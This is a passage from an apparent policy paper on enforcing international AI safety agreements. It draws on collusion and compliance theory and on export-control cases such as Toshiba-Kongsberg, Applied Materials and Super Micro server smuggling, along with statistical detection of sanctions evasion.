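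Secret deals between the supervisor and the worker undo this arrangement. In one of Tirole's examples, a supervisor samples a worker's output and counts the faulty pieces, while the principal sees only that the pieces arrived. If the principal penalises faults, the supervisor and worker are better off reporting as few as possible and sharing what they save. The principal then learns nothing and would do better without a supervisor. If the principal can see a result that depends on quality, it can tie the supervisor's pay to that result and recover part of the lost control. AI safety offers few such results, because a country's models may cause no disaster for years either because its regulator is strict or because the country has been lucky.

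In the AI case, the partner governments are the principal, the home government is the supervisor and the company is the agent. The same three roles recur at each lower link in the chain, and collusion at any link can stop bad news from reaching the partners.

The favours need not be bribes. Defence contractors hire officials they have dealt with and take the blame for the government's mistakes, and a state-owned firm can reward a lenient government with votes and an absence of strikes. Outsiders may see such a favour but be unable to prove that it was one, since a contractor can always say that it hired the official for his talent. An AI company could build a data centre in a region that the governing party needs to win, or lend engineers to a ministry. If favours like these were worth 2 to the home government in the numerical example, the chance of discovery needed to deter it would rise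 from 10% to 30%. The home government also starts with a gain of 4 before any favours, whereas Tirole's supervisor has no stake until the agent offers one.

Long relationships make collusion easier to sustain. The agent knows what it did and often what the supervisor saw, so it can tell whether the supervisor has kept their bargain, while the principal can't easily tell whether the supervisor has been loyal. An AI regulator that deals with the same few companies year after year has this kind of relationship with them. Tirole suggests that organisations respond by moving staff between posts, hiring outside consultants or imposing rigid rules that leave supervisors little discretion. A safety agreement might require a regulator to pass on every test score, even those it considers unimportant. But outside auditors can be captured too, and rigid rules don't suit a science whose tests keep changing.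 Tirole's evidence for collusion is also mostly anecdotal, drawn from French workshops, American defence procurement and university life, so it shows that the mechanism is plausible but not how common it is.

*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes a supervisor's agreement to misrepresent its findings from an agreement, made earlier, to stop monitoring. The second closely resembles tolerated defection by a government that chooses not to look. In the model, the principal can ignore this second kind of collusion if monitoring is inexpensive and likely to produce information. Thorough tests of a frontier model are expensive and often inconclusive, so partner governments probably can't ignore it.

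### Deliberate cheating or honest difficulty?

Everything so far assumes that governments and companies weigh up whether to cheat. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, think this is the wrong starting point for most treaties. States have usually agreed to a treaty because it suits them, and officials do not have time to recalculate every week whether it still does. Following a treaty rule becomes routine, and an official who proposes an outright violation needs a strong justification. On this managerial view, states often fall short without having decided to, usually because of ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity, or social or economic changes that a government can't control. Chayes and Chayes consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful value, so they prefer to clarify the rules, provide technical help and make conduct more transparent.

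Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that nobody can measure how often states comply overall, and they treat the tendency to comply as a working assumption. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high but argue that this is because states mostly choose treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. They compare this to a school orchestra that still makes few mistakes after its rehearsals are cut, because it has switched to easier music.

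One measure of a treaty's difficulty is its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. As an agreement gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In a worked example, two states begin with tariffs of 100%. To deter cheating on a 5% reduction, each must threaten to abandon the agreement for two periods. Even a threat to abandon it permanently can't sustain a reduction of more than about 37%. By this reasoning, AI companies' publication of safety frameworks would be weak evidence of whether they would delay a profitable release for three months, because publishing a framework requires so little of them.

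If the managerial view is right, companies should fall short mainly where the rules are vague or their regulator lacks expertise, whether or not they profit from it, and they should usually improve once somebody explains the rule. If the enforcement view is right, they should fall short mainly when complying would hurt them most, such as just before a rival's release, and many of these shortfalls should continue after the rule is clear. The same distinction applies to home governments, and how partners ought to respond depends on which view is right.

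We can see why by adding the cost of competent inspections, c, to the model, so that the government looks away when sG + c exceeds H/N + pR. A government with s = 0.4 and free inspections will look away unless the chance of discovery exceeds 10%. A government that gains nothing from its company but would have to spend 4 on inspections will do the same, and their partners would see the same neglect in both cases. If the partners paid half the cost of the inspections, the second government would start policing even without the threat of a penalty, while the first would carry on as before. Offering help is therefore a fairly cheap way for partners to find out which kind of government they are dealing with.

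Several of the cases that Downs and colleagues cite concern private businesses. Under a series of international fisheries commissions, rich countries could have afforded to monitor their fleets but saw little reason to make their own fishermen obey rules that other countries were likely to ignore. With oil pollution from tankers, compliance eventually improved. International rules limited discharges at sea from 1954, but for more than two decades discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments began instead to require separate tanks for ballast water on tankers. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and reduced the space for cargo.

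Supporters of the managerial view say the tanker case supports them, because inspectors can see a tank far more easily than they can trace oil in the ocean. Downs and colleagues point to the penalty. A port could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. Both explanations are probably right, since the equipment rule would have achieved little without the threat of detention, which ports would have struggled to use if violations had been hard to see. A port can also detain a foreign ship without waiting for its home country to act. Partner governments could similarly keep an unverified AI model out of their own markets, although it is harder to check for a thorough safety test than for a ballast tank.

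Governments may prefer weak penalties even if stronger ones would work. Downs and colleagues argue that political leaders expect to face irresistible pressure at home at times they can't predict. In trade agreements, leaders have therefore set penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough that they can cheat when they need to. If the same is true of AI, R will be low by design. Vague wording could serve the same purpose, so ambiguity in an AI agreement may be deliberate, although the managerial view treats it as an innocent cause of non-compliance. Downs and colleagues suggest restricting membership to states that will seldom need to defect, which might explain why many of the most demanding agreements have few members. They admit that they don't know whether governments really must choose between a demanding agreement and one with many members, and their measure of depth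 depends on guessing what states would have done without a treaty.

### How much to let inspectors see

Both schools of thought want more transparency, but inspections can reveal more than whether a state is complying. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that an arms agreement is viable only if monitoring is likely enough to detect cheating and doesn't give the monitoring state too great a military advantage. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. If every inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would also be dangerous to accept, no agreement is possible, even if both states would prefer one to an arms race.

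They find this trade-off in the attempts to disarm Iraq after the Gulf War, in great-power negotiations between the world wars and in the Cold War. Those three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. Between the wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept general limits on arms without them. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which governments could count through ordinary espionage. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. An AI company may likewise turn inspectors away for reasons other than hiding a violation.

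All these cases involve enemies or rivals. Friendly governments don't expect to bomb one another's data centres, so the military side of the trade-off should be much milder for them, but the commercial side may be just as severe. To check whether a company tested a model properly, an inspector might need to see its unreleased capabilities, its training methods and the weaknesses its own staff have found. Competitors in the partner countries would pay well for that information, and their governments might be glad for them to have it. Governments also want to keep AI's civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note in *Dual Use Deception* that states want to restrain competition in military technology without limiting valuable civilian uses, and the same frontier model files may serve both military and civilian purposes.

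Whether friendly governments can accept these leaks depends partly on how evenly matched their companies are. If all ten countries in the example have a frontier company, full compliance is worth 26 more to each of them than universal cheating. Each could lose quite a lot of commercial information and still be better off, and it would also learn some of the others' secrets. A country with a clear lead would lose more from leaks and learn less from them. If it has the only frontier company, it gains nothing from inspections abroad, and the risk of leaks is a further reason to refuse inspections at home.

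The choice of inspector raises the same difficulty. The home government's regulator is less likely to pass secrets to a foreign competitor, but it is also the most likely to collude with the company. An inspector from a partner government has less reason to protect the company but more reason to pass on what it learns. A joint team would make a secret deal with the company harder to sustain, but the company would have to trust every government represented on it.

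## Case reports: export-control breaches by companies in allied states

Under allied export controls, each government licenses and polices its own exporters, much as it would police its own AI companies under a safety agreement. Investigations of companies that broke these rules have produced detailed accounts of what the companies stood to gain, how they hid the deals and what their governments did about it. These accounts can confirm that a mechanism in the models operates, but not how often, because breaches that stay secret don't appear in case reports.

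### Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg

During the Cold War, most Western allies and Japan coordinated their export controls through the Paris-based Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). The members agreed on which goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc, but each ran its own licensing system, and CoCom had no power to punish companies. Its rules allowed members to sell the Soviet bloc machine tools with two axes, but not with three or more. An axis is a direction in which a machine can move or rotate the tool or the workpiece, and a machine that controls more axes at once can cut more complicated curves.

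The Soviet Union wanted more advanced milling machines to cut smoother, quieter propellers for its submarines. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) traces the deal to Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB. Tekmashimport approached a small Japanese trading company, Wako Koeki, which approached Toshiba Machine, a toolmaker 50.8% owned by Toshiba Corporation. In April 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four of the machines for about $17 million. Each stood two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could control nine axes at once. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned manufacturer, supplied the computerised controllers.

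Both companies got their governments' approval by misdescribing the goods. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry, MITI, that it was selling a permitted two-axis model to a civilian plant in Leningrad. *Japan Export Control Violation Cases* (Hamamoto, 2026), which draws on the records of Japan's parliament, reports that the ministry certified in August 1981 that the sale needed no licence. Toshiba Machine downgraded the machines for shipping, and Kongsberg's staff restored them in Leningrad, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold*. Kongsberg had told the Norwegian trade ministry that its controllers were for simpler equipment. Toshiba Machine later sold four five-axis machines for $10.7 million as "drilling machines", and in June 1984 it exported propeller-making software without a licence. Neither ministry seems to have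 compared the paperwork with the machines.

The two machine sales brought in about $28 million. A Japanese official later said that the executives responsible had acted for the company and not for personal gain, so managers may cheat even without the prospect of a bonus. Some employees justified the deal by saying that firms in other CoCom countries were cheating too, and reported seeing a French machine cutting a suitable propeller in the Leningrad factory. They offered this excuse after the event, so it is weak evidence of motive, but it fits Fudenberg and Koh's result that a company may cheat because it expects its rivals to.

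In December 1985 a former employee of Wako Koeki exposed the deal by writing to the chair of CoCom, and the information reached MITI through Japan's foreign ministry. By one account, he had first tried to blackmail his colleagues and Toshiba Machine. According to another, the US Defense Department was the first to suspect a breach, after it noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter. King's College London says both accounts may be true.

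MITI interviewed the people involved ten times. Toshiba Machine's employees lied and destroyed documents, apparently with their president's approval, and in March 1986 the ministry reported that it had found no clear grounds for suspecting illegal exports. The United States then took the matter up. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA officer's personal account, includes a chronology of what followed:

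- In early or mid-1986, the United States made a first protest, and Japan denied the allegations.
- In December 1986, it protested again with fuller intelligence. Japan rejected the protest, using information that Toshiba had supplied.
- In January 1987, it presented its evidence at a CoCom meeting in Paris.
- In February and March 1987, Norway began a serious investigation, while Japan again denied involvement.

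MITI reopened its inquiry only after the *Washington Times* published the story on 20 March 1987. On 30 April, Japanese police searched 14 Toshiba Machine offices and homes and took away two roomfuls of evidence, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987).

It is hard to say whether the Japanese government was deceived or preferred not to know. MITI investigated, and the company lied to it. The ministry was also short of staff. After the scandal it promised to double its export monitors to 80, while the US Commerce Department had more than 500. But Japan kept relying on the company, which had the most reason to mislead it, and a police search quickly found what ten interviews had missed. Japan's slowness also had much the same effect as leniency, because prosecutors had only three years to bring charges. The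 last of the four large machines left Japan in June 1983, so prosecutors could have brought charges over that shipment until about June 1986, three months after MITI ended its first inquiry. By the spring of 1987 the time limit had run out on all the machine sales, and prosecutors could bring charges only over later exports of parts and software.

Norway acted faster once it had the evidence but ran into the same problem. Its chief prosecutor ordered a police investigation in February 1987, and in April the government announced that the Kongsberg subsidiary involved would close. Prosecutors had charged one of eight suspects when a two-year time limit expired on 4 June. King's College London reports that Kongsberg's links to the Norwegian state made investigators reluctant to dig deeper. A government that owns the company receives much of the gain from a breach and has more to lose if an investigation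 embarrasses it.

### The penalties, and the reluctance to impose them

In March 1988 a Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $15,700, and gave two executives suspended prison sentences of ten months and one year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. The fine was less than 0.1% of the revenue from the two sales. If the company made a profit of only 1% on them, the fine alone would not have deterred it, even if it had been certain that MITI would discover the breach.

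MITI imposed a much heavier penalty, barring Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million in exports. If the company's profit margin was the same on the lost sales as on the illegal ones, the margin cancels out, and the break-even detection probability is 28/100, or 28%. The ministry later lifted the ban for exports to China, which would raise that probability. The presidents of both Toshiba companies and the chairman of the parent also resigned.

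The US Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban most Toshiba imports, which could have cost the group up to $4 billion a year in sales, and members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. The Reagan administration opposed compulsory sanctions. In its position papers, it argued that punishing companies in allied countries would make their governments less willing to cooperate, and that it would be better to "keep precise standards vague and discretion maximal". The sanctions that took effect in December 1988 were much narrower than the Senate's version. For three years, federal agencies could not buy from Toshiba Corporation, Toshiba Machine or the Norwegian companies, and nobody could import Toshiba Machine's products.

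In September 1987 Japan's parliament raised the maximum prison sentence for export violations from three years to five, which also extended the time limit for prosecution to five years, and raised the longest export ban from one year to three. Norway planned a ten-year time limit and random checks of companies' internal export procedures. These reforms came after the votes in Congress but before any American sanctions took effect, so the threat of sanctions may have been enough to prompt them. But American officials were also negotiating with both governments throughout 1987, and one case isn't enough to separate the effect of the threat from that of the diplomacy.

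Some American officials did not want more evidence against Toshiba. In August 1987 the CIA told the White House and the State Department that it had strong but inconclusive evidence that Toshiba Corporation, independently of its subsidiary, had been sending microelectronic technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. Japan promised a complete investigation and then denied any wrongdoing, and many in the administration wanted to believe the company. A senior American diplomat accused the CIA officer of trying to undermine relations with Japan, and a defence official told the agency to publish only what it could prove in court. This account comes from the officer, who was defending their own analysis, and Toshiba Corporation always maintained that it had known nothing. But it is consistent with the expectation that governments will hesitate to punish a friend, and it suggests that they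 may also discourage their own analysts from looking for evidence.

Nobody has settled how much harm the sale did. American officials at first said it had enabled Soviet shipyards to make much quieter propellers, and estimates of the damage to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion. Toshiba replied that similar French machines had reached the Soviet Union first. An unnamed American official answered in the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* that the submarines "started to get silent only after the Toshiba stuff went in". In March 1988, however, members of Japan's parliament discussed a letter in which a US assistant secretary of defense said Soviet propellers were already quiet three years before Toshiba Machine first broke the rules. Japan's trade minister said the letter contained no direct statement on whether the sale had caused the quieting, and no denial that it had.

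If the letter was right, quieter submarines may have led the Americans to a real breach, even though the breach had not made the submarines quieter. Toshiba Machine broke the rule either way. But the size of the harm matters to a government deciding how far to damage an alliance over a breach, and estimates in this case differed by a factor of 100. The harm from skipping an AI safety test may be even harder to estimate, because the test result would have shown how dangerous the model was.

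### Applied Materials

The Californian company Applied Materials makes equipment for chip factories, including ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC was one of its customers. In December 2020 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added SMIC and six of its subsidiaries to the Entity List. Nobody may send goods covered by American export rules to buyers on this list without a licence.

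The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) alleges that Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary made or attempted 56 unlicensed shipments to SMIC, worth about $126 million, between November 2020 and July 2022. According to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026), Applied Materials partly built the machines in the United States and sent them with further components to South Korea, where the subsidiary finished and tested them before shipping them to China.

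Unlike Toshiba Machine, which had lied about what it was selling, Applied Materials relied on a convenient reading of the rule. It argued that assembly in South Korea was a "substantial transformation", a customs-law concept that treats a product as coming from the country that changed it most. On that reading the finished machines were foreign and might escape American controls. The bureau rejected the argument because production had begun in the United States and the Korean stage had added few or no foreign parts. It also saw evidence of deliberate evasion, because the shipments followed an "is informed" letter, a notice to a particular company that it needs a licence. Applied Materials could have tested its reading by applying for a licence before shipping, but did not.

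The rule was American rather than joint, so the case shows little about how a government treats a company that breaks a promise to the government's allies. The American government wanted to keep this equipment from SMIC for its own reasons, so it had a strong incentive to enforce the rule. In *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security credits its Boston field office and Homeland Security Investigations with the investigation but does not say what first alerted them.

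In February 2026 Applied Materials settled for about $252.5 million, twice the value of the shipments. The penalty was the legal maximum and the second-largest in the bureau's history. The company must also audit its China-related sales twice and report the results, and it faces a three-year export ban if it breaks the terms. The executives and compliance staff responsible have left the company. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their inquiries without action.

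The break-even detection probability is the gain divided by the penalty. At an assumed profit margin of 45%, shipments worth $126 million would earn $56.7 million, and dividing that by a penalty of $252 million gives 22.5%. The value of the shipments does not affect the result, because the penalty rises in proportion to it. If the maximum penalty is twice the value, the break-even probability is always half the margin, so it is 10% at a margin of 20% and 30% at a margin of 60%.

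The calculation leaves out the time between the sales and the penalty. On average, Applied Materials paid more than four years after it shipped the goods. If the company discounts future costs at 10% a year, the penalty was worth only about two-thirds as much at the time of the sales, and the break-even probability rises to about 34%. The hope of keeping a large customer would raise that probability further, and the risk of a complete export ban would lower it. Nobody outside the company knows how likely it thought detection was.

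An AI regulator could not copy the penalty formula of twice the transaction's value, because skipping a safety test involves no transaction. It would have to base the penalty on something else, such as revenue from the model involved or, as in the EU's AI Act, the company's global revenue.

### AI servers sent through Taiwan and Southeast Asia

The third case concerns the hardware that companies use to train and run AI models. In March 2026 the US Department of Justice, in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, announced charges against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of an American server manufacturer; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The department did not name the manufacturer, but Fortune (2026) identifies it as Super Micro and the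 chips in the servers as Nvidia's. Sun has pleaded guilty. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw denies the charges. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. What follows is the prosecutors' account.

The men arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to order the servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled them in the United States, then shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and on to the buyer. The buyer had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. This is transshipment, the use of a third country to hide where goods are going. The buyer ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth reached China in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

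To hide the missing servers, the conspirators filled warehouses with thousands of non-working dummy copies. They used these to try to deceive Super Micro's compliance staff during an audit in August 2025. Before a later inspection by the Commerce Department, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to peel off labels and serial numbers, which they moved between boxes and dummies. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates that inspection to December 2025. The department's announcement does not say what started the investigation or whether the dummies fooled the auditors or the inspectors.

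An inspection is less likely to find a violation if the company knows the date in advance and can fake everything the inspectors check. Inspectors who only count boxes, for example, will accept any box with the right serial number. An AI company could similarly let inspectors test a model it had made safer for the occasion, then sell a different version. To detect this, the inspectors would have to check whether the two versions were identical, just as the Commerce Department's inspectors needed to turn the servers on.

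It is also unclear who defected in this case. Super Micro made the sales and received the money, but prosecutors have not accused the company of wrongdoing and describe its compliance team as a target of the deception. The company says the alleged conduct broke its policies and controls, according to CFO Dive. If prosecutors are right, a board member deceived the compliance staff, and a partner government that received an honest assurance from them would still have been misinformed. The same problem can arise in the chain of nested principals behind a safety test.

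China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. The export-control charge in the indictment carries up to 20 years in prison. A manager who cheats may bear only a small part of a company fine but would serve all of a prison sentence, so the threat of prison may deter managers whom even a very large corporate penalty would not. In a separate case, the Department of Justice secured guilty pleas in October 2025 from a Texas businessman and his company, Hao Global, over a scheme involving at least $160 million of chips.

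Taiwan wanted to help but had few laws it could use. In June 2026, prosecutors there raided Super Micro's office and two affiliated companies in what *Taiwan raids Super Micro office as Nvidia chip smuggling investigation widens* (Constantin, 2026) calls the island's first crackdown on AI chip smuggling. A court then detained two Super Micro employees and an executive of another firm, Albatron (Stanciuc, 2026, *Super Micro says two Taiwan staff detained in probe*). But re-exporting chips to China is not a crime in Taiwan (Zafar, 2026, *Super Micro Insists Cooperation as Taiwan Authorities Storm Offices*). In a separate case over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, Singapore's authorities charged people and companies with fraud and money laundering (Hsiao, 2026, *Singapore files additional fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case*).

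A partner government without its own export ban can still use fraud law against a company that lied to obtain the goods. Fraud law would be less useful against an AI company that skipped a test but made no false statement to anyone in that country. Each member of an AI safety agreement would need to make the forbidden conduct an offence at home, or a company could choose the member with the weakest law.

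### Nvidia's testimony

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that Huang also said the company had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that the testimony was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China.

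Much of the questioning concerned a different buyer, the Singapore-based company Megaspeed. Huang said that Nvidia was investigating whether Megaspeed or its affiliates had smuggled chips and had found no proof so far (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Megaspeed had blocked some attempts to inspect shipments. The Justice Department is also investigating.

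Huang's admission is fairly strong evidence that smuggling happens, since it was awkward for Nvidia, but it doesn't show how much occurs. His denial that Nvidia knowingly diverted chips is weaker evidence because it serves the company's interests. Nvidia earns as much from a chip sold to a smuggler's front company as from one sold to an honest buyer, so it has a commercial reason not to check buyers too closely. However, the risk of losing its export licences or facing stricter laws gives it a reason to check them.

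Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the government as well as the company. In her opening statement, she asked "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She was alleging, as the committee's senior opposition member, that the government had tolerated defection. To support this allegation, investigators would need to show what officials knew about particular buyers and when they knew it.

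### The delay before a penalty

The authorities took years to act in all three cases.

| Case | First illegal shipment | First penalty or charge | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toshiba Machine | December 1982 | May 1987 | 4 years 5 months |
| Applied Materials | November 2020 | February 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| AI servers | Scheme began around October 2023 | March 2026 | 2 years 5 months |

A frontier AI company may release several models a year. If it skipped a test on one of them and the penalty took as long as in the quickest of these cases, the model would probably be obsolete by then and the company would already have benefited from its lead. The penalty could still deter the company, but only if it outweighed years of profit and the law still allowed prosecution. The time limits for prosecution in Japan and Norway would be too short for an AI safety law.

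Rivals would also respond late, and a delay of more than two years would give a cheater plenty of time to build the kind of lead Fudenberg and Koh describe.

### What the known cases leave out

All three breaches were discovered, and they make good stories. Time's *Beware Of Machines in Disguise* introduced the Toshiba affair with "stifled whistle blowers and burned records". An exporter who forgets to look up a part number rarely gets such coverage, so deliberate fraud is probably overrepresented among well-known cases.

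Japan's official figures suggest that few export-control violations are deliberate. MITI's successor, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), analyses violations every year. Its latest analysis, *外為法違反事案の分析結果について* (2025), covers cases decided in the fiscal year that ended in March 2025. The most common cause, at 32%, was that the exporter had not checked the goods against the control list or had assumed that they were not on it. Another 15% came from wrong classification or misreading the law, and 19% from a lack of internal rules or staff structure. Only 2% were deliberate. In 69% of cases the ministry was satisfied with a report in which the company explained the cause and promised not to repeat the violation.

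Most violators in fiscal 2024 were small firms: 61% had capital of 300 million yen or less (roughly $2 million), and 64% had 300 or fewer employees. The pattern varies from year to year, as METI's earlier analyses show. These are *外為法違反事案分析* (2022) and two documents, from January and December 2024, with the same title as the latest analysis.

| Fiscal year | Capital of 300 million yen or less | 300 employees or fewer | Sanction or public warning |
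|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 56% | 49% | 7% |
| 2022 | 62% | 58% | 0% |
| 2023 | 45% | 51% | 3% |
| 2024 | 61% | 64% | 0% |

The last column shows how often the ministry used the penalties it reserves for serious, deliberate violations. The ministry does not publish the number of cases, but the percentages in its breakdowns are consistent with about 33 cases in fiscal 2023 and 80 in fiscal 2024. If those totals are right, it used these penalties in one case in the first year and two in the second. Numbers this small can easily double or fall to zero by chance. The figures also can't show that small firms break the rules more often than large ones, because most firms are small and the ministry does not say how many firms of each size export controlled goods.

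The statistics also include only the violations that somebody found. In fiscal 2024, customs officers found 59% of them by checking companies' records after the goods had left. Companies found 30% themselves, outsiders pointed out 7%, the ministry found 4% and the police found none. Records checks are good at catching a part that nobody classified, but much less likely to catch a nine-axis machine whose official certificate describes it as a two-axis one.

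Suppose exporters commit 900 violations by mistake and 100 on purpose, and audits find 10% of the mistakes but only 2% of the frauds. The ministry would record 90 mistakes and 2 frauds and conclude that about 2% of violations were deliberate, when the true share was 10%. Official statistics therefore probably understate the share of fraud among all violations, while famous cases probably overstate it. The true share could lie almost anywhere between the two.

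Companies that had filed an internal compliance programme with the ministry found 61% of their own violations, compared with 17% for companies that had not. The programmes may work, but careful companies are also more likely to file one. Honest companies are also more likely to report what they find, so the comparison is weak evidence about companies that are trying to hide something.

The ministry's data partly support the managerial view that most non-compliance comes from confusion or a lack of capacity, at least for routine violations. Frontier AI companies have large legal departments and should make fewer of the mistakes typical of small exporters, but some of the ministry's anonymised examples could happen at any company. In one, an exporter replaced a discontinued product with a new one, assumed the new one was exempt because its performance was equivalent, and never classified it.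 An AI company could make the same mistake with an improved AI model. In another, an employee facing a deadline decided alone that the goods were not subject to export controls and shipped them without a supervisor's approval.

In a third example, a company stored controlled technical information on a cloud service where its foreign subsidiary could freely read it. The company did not realise that this counted as an export. Transfers of technology made up only 16% of violations in fiscal 2024, and the rest involved goods. Some of that gap may reflect how the violations came to light, because customs officers have records of goods that cross a border but usually not of files opened abroad. Breaches of an AI safety agreement would mostly resemble opening a file abroad rather than shipping goods.

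Which breaches become known also depends on which governments want to investigate. American authorities drove all three investigations, so the cases are skewed toward breaches of rules that the United States cares about. Toshiba's lawyers complained in 1987 that Washington had not singled out the British, French and German companies that had also sold strategic equipment. A breach that no powerful partner complains about may never be recorded. Without American pressure, the official account of the Toshiba case might have ended in March 1986, when MITI reported no clear grounds for suspicion.

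## Statistical detection of sanctions evasion

Case reports cover only discovered breaches. Economists can sometimes find signs of undiscovered ones, because hidden trade may still affect records that people keep for other reasons, such as collecting taxes or trading shares. These methods can measure evasion across thousands of products, but they seldom reveal who was responsible. Much of the best recent evidence concerns the sanctions imposed on Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

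### Goods that never arrived

Most international shipments produce two records, one in the country they leave and one in the country they enter. Each country's figures are the mirror statistics of the other's, and researchers can use them when the other's are missing. *High-priority battlefield items and television sets* (Korhonen and Simola, 2024) studies Russia's imports through its partners' export figures because Russia no longer publishes detailed figures of its own. If both countries publish figures, researchers can also look for goods that one recorded sending and the other never recorded receiving.

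*Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) made this comparison for exports from the EU and Britain to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. All three belong to a customs union with Russia, and European goods often reach them overland through Russia. According to RFE/RL's *How Central Asia Helps Russia Circumvent Sanctions*, a Kazakh or Kyrgyz company orders goods that Western countries won't sell to Russia and gives its own country as the destination. The goods come off the lorry or train in Russia, where a Russian customer takes ownership.

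The two records rarely match exactly, even in honest trade. Goods that leave in December may arrive in January. Import figures include freight and insurance, which export figures leave out. Customs officers also watch imports more closely because they collect tax on them. Chupilkin and colleagues therefore looked for a sudden change in the ratio between the two records and checked whether the change was larger for goods under sanctions. The invented figures below show the calculation.

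| Goods and year | Recorded as sent | Recorded as received |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps (under sanctions), 2021 | 100 | 105 |
| Pumps (under sanctions), 2022 | 300 | 210 |
| Furniture (no sanctions), 2021 | 100 | 105 |
| Furniture (no sanctions), 2022 | 120 | 120 |

In 2021 the destination recorded 105% of the value of the pumps sent to it. At that ratio it should have recorded pump imports worth 315 in 2022, but it recorded only 210, so a third of the pumps never arrived. The missing pumps were worth 100 at the exporters' prices, which is half of the 200 increase in pump exports. The ratio for furniture also fell, by 5 percentage points, perhaps because the war disrupted record-keeping. Subtracting this from the 35-point fall for pumps leaves 30 points specific to goods under sanctions.

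In the real data, the ratio for the three countries was stable from 2017 to 2021. It then fell by more than 40 percentage points in 2022 and further in 2023, and more than $2 billion of goods went missing in each of those two years. For one group of engine parts, the ratio fell from 95% to 17% in a single year. Goods that never arrived made up about half of the exports to the three countries above the usual prewar level.

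Two comparisons make an innocent explanation unlikely and suggest that evasion was concentrated where nobody made a second record of the goods. The effect was about ten times smaller for other neutral countries bordering the customs union, where officials usually record whether goods have left the union. There was also no significant increase in lost trade with India, which trades heavily with both Russia and the EU but does not border the customs union.

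Goods not under sanctions also went missing, though less often. Russian buyers may have used the same route for these goods because many Western companies had left the Russian market voluntarily. If so, subtracting the fall for these goods, as in the furniture example, understates how much the sanctions and boycotts together increased the practice.

Chupilkin and colleagues also looked for false descriptions like the one Toshiba Machine gave its milling machines. For example, the EU restricted exports of X-ray equipment for non-medical uses but not for dentistry, so an exporter could label non-medical equipment as dental. Exports to the three countries of products closely related to restricted ones became somewhat more common. But Russian buyers who could no longer get the restricted products may have switched to the permitted ones, and the researchers conclude that relabelling was not important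 overall.

Evasion responded to enforcement. After the EU restricted the transit through Russia of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, in February 2023, losses of these goods in transit declined relative to losses of other goods, but did not stop. Exports of goods under sanctions to the three countries rose less for products whose buyers typically need a letter of credit, a bank's guarantee of payment. The banks on both sides must check their customers and have paid large fines for breaking sanctions. This is indirect evidence that an intermediary with its own money at risk can deter evasion.

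Statistical detection can also be fairly quick. The new supply routes took two to four months to appear, and *The Eurasian roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2023) had documented the missing goods by October 2023, 19 months after most of the sanctions began. The quickest of the three export-control cases took 29 months to reach a charge, but that required identifying defendants, whereas the researchers had only found a pattern.

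### Separating evasion from lawful trade

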